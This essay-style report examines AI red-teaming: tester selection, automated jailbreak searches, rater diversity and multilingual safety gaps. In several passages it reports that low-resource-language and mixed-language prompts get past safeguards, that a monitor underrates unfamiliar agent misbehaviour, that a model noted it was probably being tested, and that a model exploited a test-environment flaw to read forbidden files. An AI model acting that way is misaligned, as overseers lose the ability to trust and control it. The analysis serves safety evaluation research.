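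OpenAI has also asked outside experts what its biology tests should look for. It held a two-day meeting with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other scientific and biosecurity leaders about models that might one day help an expert create a new pathogen. OpenAI says they improved its understanding of the danger, its choice of tests and its list of possible safeguards. It also surveyed 14 outside experts when deciding what scores on three new biology tests should cause concern. These people had much more say than most red-teamers in what the company would treat as dangerous.

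Developers did not necessarily have to choose between specialists and a broader pool. In 2024, OpenAI had chemists and anthropologists on the same project. People outside the sciences also have rare expertise. A benefits adviser, for example, knows which wrong answer would leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, which very few virologists know. Severe harms deserve more of the testing budget because the worst case is so much worse, but developers can still spend some of it on experts in less severe harms.

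### Programs in place of people

OpenAI now automates much of its red-teaming. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The company also trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and improve through practice against them. For Astra, OpenAI estimated that one part of the automated testing took 200,000 hours, but it counted only the computing used by the model under attack, so the two totals do not show whether the effort grew or shrank.

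The programs don't tire, they spare people from reading upsetting material, and they can repeat every old attack on each new version. OpenAI's own red-teamers, human and automated, could also see the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. When OpenAI tested Astra, its searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that yielded help with hacking, and it then added fixes. The four private organisations, which combined people with automated methods, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

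That comparison is unfair to the outside testers. They could see which safeguard had blocked them, but OpenAI does not describe giving them the private reasoning that its own team had. Their jailbreaks also counted only if they unlocked something that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked whether the model remained capable enough to be dangerous. The card doesn't establish whether the jailbreaks from the internal searches would have met that standard, or whether OpenAI had fixed them before the outsiders began.

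The standard for what counts as harmful has more effect on whose objections get through. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 decided for themselves what was harmful, and OpenAI's testers in 2024 had instructions to look for new risks. An automated attacker and the program that grades its attempts both need a target that someone has already defined. The four private organisations also worked towards a target set by OpenAI's policies. Testing against a set target is a sensible way to find out whether a safeguard works, but it cannot bring in the objection that the policy is wrong or that it overlooks some group of people altogether.

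OpenAI has measured a version of this problem in a related system. It uses an AI monitor to grade its coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and at the time of GPT-5.5 its staff mainly reviewed cases graded 3 or 4. To test how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI deleted the description of one category at a time and reran the monitor. It still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases it had previously graded 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them. The monitor usually still detected a problem, but often graded it too low for staff to be likely to review it. OpenAI said it was building further stages to escalate unusual cases. These percentages may not carry over to chatbots, but there is little reason to expect an automated grader to do better with harms to people whom its instructions never mention.

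Developers also use programs to simulate ordinary users. In its mental-health tests for Astra, OpenAI ran long conversations between the model and simulated users and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's policies. Two years earlier, it tested how GPT-4o handled accents by using a speech program to read written questions aloud in 27 voices, based on recordings of English speakers from many countries. The model did slightly but not significantly worse with these voices than with OpenAI's own. OpenAI warned that artificial speech might not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. It probably also missed stammering, which a single human tester who stammers could have covered.

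### Users who test without knowing it

Members of the public do influence these tests in one increasingly important way, because OpenAI builds many of its evaluations from their conversations with earlier models. To check Astra's accuracy, it used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured whether Astra made the same mistake. Objections raised after an earlier model's release were thus used to test Astra before its own.

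For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tried to forecast how the model would behave in public. It took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the final reply in each with one from the new model, and had a program label the results. The test predicted that sexual content that broke the rules would rise about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies on mental health would fall about 40%. OpenAI judged the increase acceptable. No recruited pool could match the range of people and subjects in such a sample, and these users were using ChatGPT for their own purposes rather than acting out what a company imagined they might do.

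Even so, the people in the sample have no say in how OpenAI interprets it. A program uses the company's categories to decide whether a reply was harmful, and nobody asks the person who received it. OpenAI left out users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve models, as well as conversations that included images or sound. People who don't use ChatGPT appear only when somebody else mentions them. If a landlord asks for help writing a subtly negative reference that will get a tenant's next application rejected, the conversation may be in the sample, but the landlord is the only person in it who could have flagged the reply.

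### Pay, access and time

In 2022, Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour, earning $15 to $19, at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork workers received $20 an hour. The researchers warned workers about upsetting material, let them avoid subjects they could not face, and found that most enjoyed the task. As of 2026, Anthropic requires the platforms it uses to follow its standards for workers' wellbeing and to share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", but the card's paragraph on the subject gives no rates.

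Paying workers by the set may help explain why 50 people did so much of the work in 2022, since it rewards those who can do the task quickly and often, but not those who spend an afternoon on one strange reply. A developer that wants to find unfamiliar problems would do better to pay workers for their time.

Specialist organisations can also be short of time. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra, and on two of those days it had high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. GPT-4o's testers had nearly four months between them, though with a much less capable model. To its credit, OpenAI published Apollo's reservations, which suggest that a tester's name in a system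 card is a poor guide to how much testing took place.

The four private organisations, by contrast, have worked with OpenAI over several launches, which helps them learn its policies and refine their methods. OpenAI asks them for records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix the faults. The long relationship may also make them less willing to tell a regular client that it has asked the wrong question.

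By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work from within a developer. METR does this at Anthropic, and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire do it at OpenAI. An embedded assessor might raise a concern while a model is still in training, and would not have to fit the work into three days. But all four organisations specialise in studying AI models, so the arrangement brings expert objections forward while tenants and job applicants still depend on one of those experts to consider them.

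Outside testers' influence over the launch is harder to establish. Anthropic says their input contributes to its assessments of severe risks and its decisions about release. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic itself rated the incident's severity as low, reported it and released the model.

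## How the make-up of a group changes which failures it finds

When a developer leaves a group out of its testing, it may lose very little or almost everything they could have told it, depending on how much more likely they are than other testers to notice a failure. Suppose that each tester from group g has a probability p_g of noticing a particular failure, and that the pool contains n_g testers from that group. Each of them misses the failure with probability 1 − p_g, so if testers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p_g)^(n_g). Multiplying the groups' probabilities together gives the chance that the whole pool misses the failure.

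A pool of 100 testers might be checking a system for a failure that the people it affects notice one time in five (p = 0.2) and everyone else notices one time in a thousand (p = 0.001).

| Affected testers among the 100 | Calculation | Chance that the pool misses the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999^100 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.999^99 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.8^5 × 0.999^95 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.8^10 × 0.999^90 | 10% |

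With these numbers, adding one affected tester helps about as much as adding 223 others.

The chance of finding a failure depends on how many testers it affects, so a pool that represents the population proportionally is likely to miss failures that affect only a small group. In a proportional pool of 100, a group that makes up 10% of the population has ten testers, who will probably find the failure, while a group that makes up 1% has one, who probably won't. To get ten testers from the smaller group without over-representing it, the developer would have to recruit 1,000 people.

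A pool of 100 testers can include ten people from each of ten groups, but many products affect more groups than that. Suppose there are 20, each exposed to one failure of this kind. A developer that recruits ten testers from each of ten groups will miss about ten of the 20 failures, nearly all of them in the groups it left out. If it recruits five from every group instead, it will miss about six. Each additional tester from a group is less likely to find something new, so a pool of the same size finds more failures when it is spread across more groups.

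If 10,000 affected people use the system after release, the chance that none of them notices the failure is 0.8^10,000, which is effectively zero. Most of them won't tell the company, but even if only one in a thousand of those who notice the failure reports it, the company has an 86% chance of receiving at least one report. A developer that hears of a serious problem within days of a launch may therefore have tested carefully for months, but with a group of 100 that included too few of the people affected.

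### From meeting a failure to being believed

The probability p covers several steps. A tester has to encounter the failure, recognise it as a failure, report it, and convince someone at the company that it matters. Groups can differ at any of these steps. On the city's complaints line imagined earlier, callers who stammer encounter the fault on most of their calls, while other callers may never encounter it. Anyone can get an insulting reply in Tamil by pasting in a Tamil question, but only a good reader of Tamil will recognise the insult. A tester in a hurry may decide that a problem isn't worth the time to write up. A reviewer may conclude from a report that the tester is too sensitive.

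Suppose that an affected tester has a 90% chance of meeting the failure, a 70% chance of recognising it when they meet it, an 80% chance of reporting it once they recognise it, and a 40% chance of being believed when they report it. The product is about 20%, the value of p in the worked example. If reviewers believed such reports twice as often, p would rise to 40%, and a pool with five affected testers would miss the failure about 7% of the time instead of 30%. Recruiting five more affected testers instead would reduce the miss rate only to 10%. A developer can therefore gain as much by handling reports better as by recruiting more affected testers.

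This calculation assumes that each report has an independent chance of being believed. But the same reviewer may read them all, and a reviewer who thinks stammering is too rare to matter is as likely to reject the fifth report as the first.

### The five-user rule

Usability researchers have used a simpler version of the formula, with only one group of testers, since the 1990s. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) examined studies in which people tried out an interface, or evaluators inspected it, to find the places where users would go wrong. It estimated the number of problems that i people would find as N(1 − (1 − λ)^i), where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one person finds an average problem. The curve closely fitted data from 11 studies, but λ varied from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31. Five people would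 find 84% of the problems if λ were at the mean, but 47% if it were 0.12.

Many designers concluded from this work that five users are enough. SIGCHI Bulletin's *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001) describes a study by Jared Spool and his colleagues in which 18 users failed to find even half of a website's predicted problems. Part of the trouble is that some problems are harder to find than others, which an average doesn't show. If each user has a 60% chance of finding each obvious problem and a 2% chance of finding each obscure one, and there are equal numbers of both, the average is still 31%. But five users find only 54% of the problems, including nearly all the obvious ones and about a tenth of the rest.

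A problem can be obscure because it is subtle or because it affects few people. In one of the studies that Nielsen and Landauer used, 15 people trying out an office program ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person each. A developer that stops testing an AI model when its testers no longer find new problems could stop too early. The testers may have reported everything they are able to notice while the model still has many faults.

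The formula also assumes that testers work independently and put in equal effort. Testers who come from the same charity and follow the same instructions tend to try the same things. If ten affected testers overlap so much that they find only what one would, the chance of a miss in the worked example rises from 10% back to 73%. Effort was very uneven in Anthropic's 2022 pool of testers, and affected people who test only occasionally will find less than the formula predicts.

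### Who attacks and who judges

The figures of 0.2 and 0.001 are invented, and the real gap between groups has to be measured by experiment. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring it in red-teaming. In January 2024, the researchers, who worked at Google, had 225 people attack one of the company's "proprietary" models, which was either unreleased or undisclosed. The attackers produced 8,360 conversations, and 286 people, many of them also attackers, judged the results. Each attacker received randomly generated instructions naming a rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

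The design separated skill at provoking a failure from skill at recognising one. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks, and outsiders made the other half. Group members normally rated the conversations too, but the researchers collected extra ratings from outsiders for comparison.

| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
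| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations rated as breaking the hate-speech rule | 50% | 40–41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations rated as breaking the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.33–0.37 |

Members were no better than outsiders at making the model break the intended rule, but they were more likely to judge that it had produced hate speech. For the two rules combined, members rated 45% of conversations as violations. The main text of *STAR* gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits the rates for each rule much better. The gap is therefore about six or seven percentage points, rather than the 15 that the main text implies.

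Members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders objected more often when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were readier to accept a disclaimer as sufficient. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both groups, so some of these differences may come from differences in the conversations.

*STAR* suggests that outsiders can carry out an attack once somebody has specified it, but it doesn't show whether they would have thought of the attack themselves. Weidinger and colleagues told the attackers which group to target and which rule to break, so nobody had to think of the harm unprompted. An affected person's experience probably helps most at that step. A woman who has spent years being talked over by mechanics may think of asking a chatbot about her car, and no instruction in the experiment would have led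 an outsider to try that.

### How much raters' backgrounds matter

Other studies ask people to judge finished material instead of attacking a system, and mostly find that background has a small effect on average. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) recruited 637 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. People from 20 to 30 of these combinations rated each of 1,000 AI-generated images together with its prompt. A randomly chosen harm rating from a woman was higher than one from a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters the figure was 0.57. For the youngest and oldest age groups it was 0.503, which was statistically significant but too small to matter.

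Small average differences between groups can still change the outcome for particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the others would probably have passed. White raters, by contrast, missed 17 that the others caught. These are about 4% to 6% of the bias images. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with disputed cases, so the share would probably be lower in a developer's everyday material, but a service that produces millions of images would still have many such cases.

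*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four collections of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive posts and reached a more sceptical result. Its statistical model allowed for individuals who rate everything harshly and posts that offend nearly everyone. In two of the collections, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Combinations of rater characteristics and post content mattered more. In one collection, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, women appeared to give higher ratings to posts containing slurs about prostitution.

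Maurer and colleagues also split the raters of one collection into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both, so a developer that recruits a few people from a demographic group can't assume that another few would have said the same. The researchers set a demanding threshold for counting an effect and may have missed some weak ones. Still, their results suggest choosing testers for experience relevant to the harm. Someone rejected for a flat by an automated system probably knows more about tenant screening than someone who matches the typical applicant's age and sex.

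People outside a group can overestimate harm to it as well as underestimate it. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three of each post's six raters belonged to the group it concerned. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts, usually because outsiders saw harm that members did not. In posts about Asian people, though, outsiders tended to miss harm. With only three raters on each side, two panels from the same group would often disagree too, so group membership can't explain the whole 27.5%. Even so, a developer that relies on outsiders risks suppressing harmless speech by the people it means to protect, as well as overlooking insults to them.

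These differences are much smaller than the 200-to-1 ratio in the worked example. In *STAR*, members had a 50% chance of flagging a conversation for hate speech, and outsiders had a 40% chance. If five people rated a conversation independently, all five would miss it 3% of the time at the members' rate and 8% of the time at the outsiders' rate. So if one flag is enough, the make-up of a panel matters only modestly for harms that most people can recognise when shown them.

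But the rater studies showed everyone the same material, so they measured whether people recognize a failure and not whether they would encounter it. To see a failure, no rater had to own a particular disability aid, speak with a stammer or have a landlord's reference written about them. The largest gaps between groups are probably in who encounters a failure, but these studies can neither confirm nor rule that out.

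### What a majority vote hides

Developers commonly combine ratings by majority vote, which greatly reduces a minority's influence because one rater's flag often isn't enough. If a tenth of the population always recognises a harm and nobody else does, five randomly chosen raters have a 41% chance of including at least one person who recognises it, but only a 0.9% chance of including the three needed for a majority. A larger panel makes a majority even less likely, because the minority's share of the panel tends to be closer to a tenth.

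*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected enough ratings to study such disagreements in detail. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, chosen for a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

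Google's own safety specialists labelled the same conversations. They rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when a majority of the diverse raters had rated them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A majority vote counts a conversation as safe even if 40 out of 104 people object, so this gap reflects the voting rule as well as any failure by the raters to catch harm. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic characteristics influenced judgments more than others.

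In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the DICES ratings to study why raters had disagreed. They trained a simple set of rules to imitate each rater, then compared it with rules that imitated the experts. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was offensive, even if the chatbot had replied well. Others had noticed a gap in the instructions. They thought it was harmful for the chatbot to change the subject instead of correcting a falsehood, while the experts had labelled this safe.

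Demographic groups also differed in what they considered unsafe. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority did not. They kept the ratings of all 123 people, including those whose work the original team had rejected, so carelessness may account for some of the disagreement.

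Acting on every flag would mean acting on many harmless replies. If each of 100 raters wrongly flags a harmless reply 1% of the time, 63% of harmless replies will receive at least one flag. Developers can't tell a rare insight from a mistake by counting votes. *STAR* offers a better method. When two raters' scores were far apart, a third person read both explanations before giving a rating, and usually weighed the two arguments instead of picking a side. This takes more time per case, but it lets one well-informed rater prevail over another who hasn't thought of the problem.

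### When someone or something else can stand in

Developers can't recruit every group for every test, so they need to know when a substitute will do. The easiest is to ask existing testers to think about other people. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. The differences between groups were smaller on the second question; the figure for Black and White raters, for example, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that people generally gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and that this gap was wider among White raters than among the rest. People do make some allowance for harms they don't feel themselves, but their guesses about others can be wrong even when they agree.

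Experts can find more faults if they know both the method and the subject. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared people inspecting an interface for faults. Usability specialists found more than non-specialists, and "double experts", who also knew that kind of interface, found the most. For a telephone banking system, the average non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, the average specialist 41% and the average double expert 60%, according to figures in the 1993 paper with Landauer. By analogy, a speech therapist who has also tested voice software might predict the fault in the complaints line without calling it.

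Expertise in a company's safety policy is less reliable for this purpose. The specialists in DICES were stricter than the crowd, but those who had rated the images in *Whose View of Safety?* before the study missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters considered harmful, as did two automated safety filters. The specialists and both filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias images. They did better on sexual images, which are easier to define in a written policy. The policy, as the specialists applied it, let through images that many people found harmful. This doesn't prove that the specialists lacked relevant experience, because they were applying a policy while the diverse raters were saying how harmful an image seemed.

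A language model told to imitate a group is a poor substitute for it so far. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, to rate the images as, for example, a South Asian woman from Generation X would. Its scores correlated with those of the people it was imitating at about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the description, the correlation was 0.02. The much larger models of 2026 may do better, but a developer would need real people's ratings to find out.

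Automated tests can still improve if they include details about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), automated judges scored the safety of financial and health advice from three leading models on a seven-point scale. They gave scores of about 5 without any information about the user, and 5 or 6 when the user was described as being in comfortable circumstances. The more vulnerable the user, the more the scores given without this information overestimated safety. For example, advice to cut spending on food could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, even if it is sensible for someone else. Adding such details to a test takes little work, but a person still has to know which details matter.

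A substitute therefore works best for a failure that somebody has already found and can describe. Once a caller has explained the problem with the complaints line, engineers can record speech with long pauses and play it to every new version. Callers who stammer are then free to look for faults that nobody has described.

### Opening the testing to the public

Some organisers have tried to widen the pool by inviting the public. The best-known attempt took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where visitors spent three days attacking eight models from leading developers. *STAR* compares samples of the visitors' conversations with the models to conversations from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming, conversations from its own red-teaming, and conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory. The researchers used software to help group the conversations by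 subject.

| Source of conversations | Most common subjects | Share in the "advice, recommendation" group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | Help with malicious acts (21%), sexual or creative writing (16%), crime (15%) | 0.5% |
| DEF CON visitors, 2023 | Refusals and AI training (18%), personal and financial data (13%), passwords and account security (12%) | 0.4% |
| *STAR* participants, 2024 | Gender and race bias (25%), racism (16%), medicine (14%) | 1.3% |
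| Real users' flags, 2023 | Advice and recommendations (30%), software and image analysis (13%), refusals and AI training (11%) | 30% |

Visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference, concentrated on secrets and passwords. The people in *STAR* concentrated on bias and medicine because their instructions told them to. All three pools almost completely missed the largest group of complaints from real users, who were asking for advice. They better covered a neighbouring group of conversations about recommendations and facts, so the boundaries between groups are rough, but the difference is too large for labelling alone to explain.

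The comparison isn't controlled, because the models, instructions and years differed along with the people. The software may also have sorted conversations partly by their style, and the table counts the topics people discussed, including attacks that failed. Still, the comparison suggests that inviting more people won't make testing resemble ordinary use if they all come to break something, whereas ordinary users find faults in a chatbot's advice because they wanted the advice.

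Singapore's government tried choosing testers for what they knew. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought in people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The testers drew out stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality in both English and regional languages. The organisers aimed for coverage and did not try to make the group representative of Asia's population. No matched group of outsiders attacked the same models with the same instructions, so we can't tell from the challenge how many of these stereotypes a panel of Americans would have missed.

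Knowing a harm well doesn't make someone good at getting a model to produce it. At a February 2024 event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants red-teamed AI and also tried it out on matters important to Black residents. One participant thought most people there were beginners and the session gave them too much to take in at once. Pairing such testers with experienced red-teamers would make use of both kinds of knowledge. *STAR* gives some reason to expect this to work, since testers from outside a group attacked the model as effectively as the group's members once they had a target.

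Less is known about what developers did with the results. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, points out that public events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built. Participants at DEF CON could report faults, but they had no say in what the models were for and no authority to make companies fix the faults. Some companies may have fixed what participants found or used it to train later models. But without a public record linking each finding to a response, participants can't tell whether anyone acted on their objections.

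## Which harms are left for outsiders to find

If testers tend to miss failures they would never encounter themselves, the failures left at release should disproportionately affect people developers seldom consult. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. A direct test would require knowing who tested each model and which failures emerged after release, but developers rarely disclose who their testers were. Researchers have instead counted which harms developers write about at release and which outsiders study later. They have also compared how safely the same model behaves in different languages, which comes closer to a direct test.

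### What developers publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers the reports that developers published with 186 model releases and 248 further sources that appeared after release. Third parties produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17, while the other 20 came from developers who had tested rivals' models alongside their own. Annotators looked for seven kinds of social impact and scored the level of detail from 0 to 3. They gave a 0 for no mention, a 1 for a vague remark that the developer had checked for something, a 2 for a result with little about the method, and a 3 for enough detail for readers to understand the test. Two annotators scored 390 of the items independently and gave the same score 85% of the time.

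Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. This comparison favors third parties because a release report that leaves out privacy scores 0 for privacy, while an outside researcher who studies only bias gets no privacy score at all. A calculation from the study's tables puts the average for release reports at about 1.7 on the impacts they mentioned. Outsiders still gave more detail, but roughly half of the gap comes from impacts that developers left out. The 0.77 also seems to include results that developers published later. In release reports alone, companies averaged 0.56. Google had the highest average of any developer, at 1.30. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, and xAI scored 0 on everything in all three of its releases.

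Reuel and colleagues sorted the reports by impact but did not record who suffers from each one, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Impact | Release reports that did not mention it | Third-party results | People likely to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour of labelling data and moderating content | 92% | 0 | Data workers |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 | People whose details are in the training data |
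| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 | Minorities and women |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 | Speakers of less-tested languages and dialects |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 | Residents near data centres, among others |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 | Universities and small firms that can't afford to compete |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 | Targets of abuse |

Data workers receive the least coverage. Only 8% of release reports mentioned their labour, and the study found no third-party results on it. Its searches covered peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, which rank models by test score, so a newspaper investigation or a union's complaint would not have counted. Outside researchers also can't tell from a model's replies what a labeller earned or had to watch. The moderator who watched videos of the war in her home country knew about that harm first-hand, but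 no test of the finished model could have uncovered it.

The environmental category is less closely tied to the concerns of residents near data centres. It covers power, emissions and hardware, so a developer could earn full marks without mentioning noise or the local water supply. One interviewee said that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". A developer using such a provider could not find the residents to consult, and residents would not know which model to complain about.

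Minorities are better off in one respect, because outsiders publish a great deal about bias, but most of it appears after release. Developers' own results can also be late, as when OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model. Outsiders also concentrate on well-known American models, followed by Chinese ones, so people who use an obscure model may have nobody looking for its faults.

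Reporting on environmental impact and bias has declined. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. The average bias score fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. These averages fluctuate because different developers release models in different quarters, but individual companies also began reporting less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release in the sample, and Google and Anthropic show similar trends.

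Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons, five of them at companies. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said of bias that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another thought that companies kept quiet about the environment because it had become "a touchy subject". Hate speech gets more attention because an offensive reply embarrasses a company and its business customers. A third employee said that good tests don't exist for most of these impacts and that designing them takes a great deal of time.

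These scores measure only what developers published. A company may have tested for bias without publishing the results, and the remark about the environment suggests that some omissions are deliberate. The scores also don't measure who took part. A developer could earn a 3 for bias by running a standard set of questions and explaining it well, without consulting anyone from a minority. Another could consult a disability charity for months, write nothing about it and score 0. The study therefore shows which harms a reader of release reports would have to learn about elsewhere, but it can't show that developers found fewer failures where they consulted fewer people.

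### The same request in another language

Language allows a better test because researchers can give the same model the same request in English and in Swahili and compare the replies. In 2023, a team translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little digitised text even if many people speak them, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. Newer models mostly refuse such requests. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), only a DeepSeek model gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any of the four low-resource languages tested.

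A smaller gap remains between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but when the same prompts were put to it in five other languages, 35 of its 375 replies were unsafe. That is 9.3%, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a true rate of 9.3% would answer all 75 prompts safely less than once in a thousand tries. But one program translated the prompts and another judged the replies, and both may be less reliable outside English. No Yoruba speaker, for example, had checked the Yoruba labels.

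*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere, in which human judges found a modest gap between English and other languages. The government bodies put prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and people who knew each language judged whether the replies were safe and relevant. On average the judges accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Resistance to jailbreaks was weakest, and judges accepted only around 50% of at least one model's replies in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

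The exercise also compared the human judges with an automated one. The two disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the automated judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. A developer that grades its multilingual tests automatically would pass many of these replies, and would need readers of Japanese or Telugu to find them.

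Questions about local conflicts produce less consistent behaviour. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and Llama 4, on 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and politics, which native speakers translated into 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Only 12.8% of the prompts drew the same label in all 12 languages. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because even if each language had an independent 84% chance of drawing a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. GPT-4o's errors must also account for some of the disagreement, since its labels did not always match those of human reviewers. The models also differed widely. Grok-3 gave safe replies 84% of the time, while almost half of the replies from an older, small Qwen model were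 unsafe. Claude refused 27% of the prompts, and a quarter of the full set were harmless questions included as a check.

Many people in multilingual countries mix languages within a sentence, but most safety tests don't include such sentences. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time in mixed-language versions. In some Arabic and Hindi cases the rate was above 90%. These were deliberate attacks, but the researchers saw the same weakness with mixed-language text that ordinary users had written. They also describe experiments in which correcting a model's knowledge in English often failed to correct it in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. If developers' fixes have the same limitation, a complaint from a Tamil speaker could lead to a fix that works only in English.

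A moderation system can block people's ordinary posts while letting through abuse of those same people. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems that flag harmful messages in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. For one system, the language with the most harmless messages wrongly flagged was also the one with the most harmful messages missed.

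### Harms missing from the tests

Domino and Weedon (2026) point out in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that any such experiment begins with a list of harms that people have chosen. Researchers from Africa and Asia object that the usual lists leave out much of what goes wrong in their countries. Better translation would not solve this, because a perfect Hausa version of an American test would still cover American harms.

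Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help build a weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system. For example, a credit-scoring system may exclude informal workers, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but objects that a model can pass every test for them and still do harm in a country where courts and regulators are too weak to remedy it.

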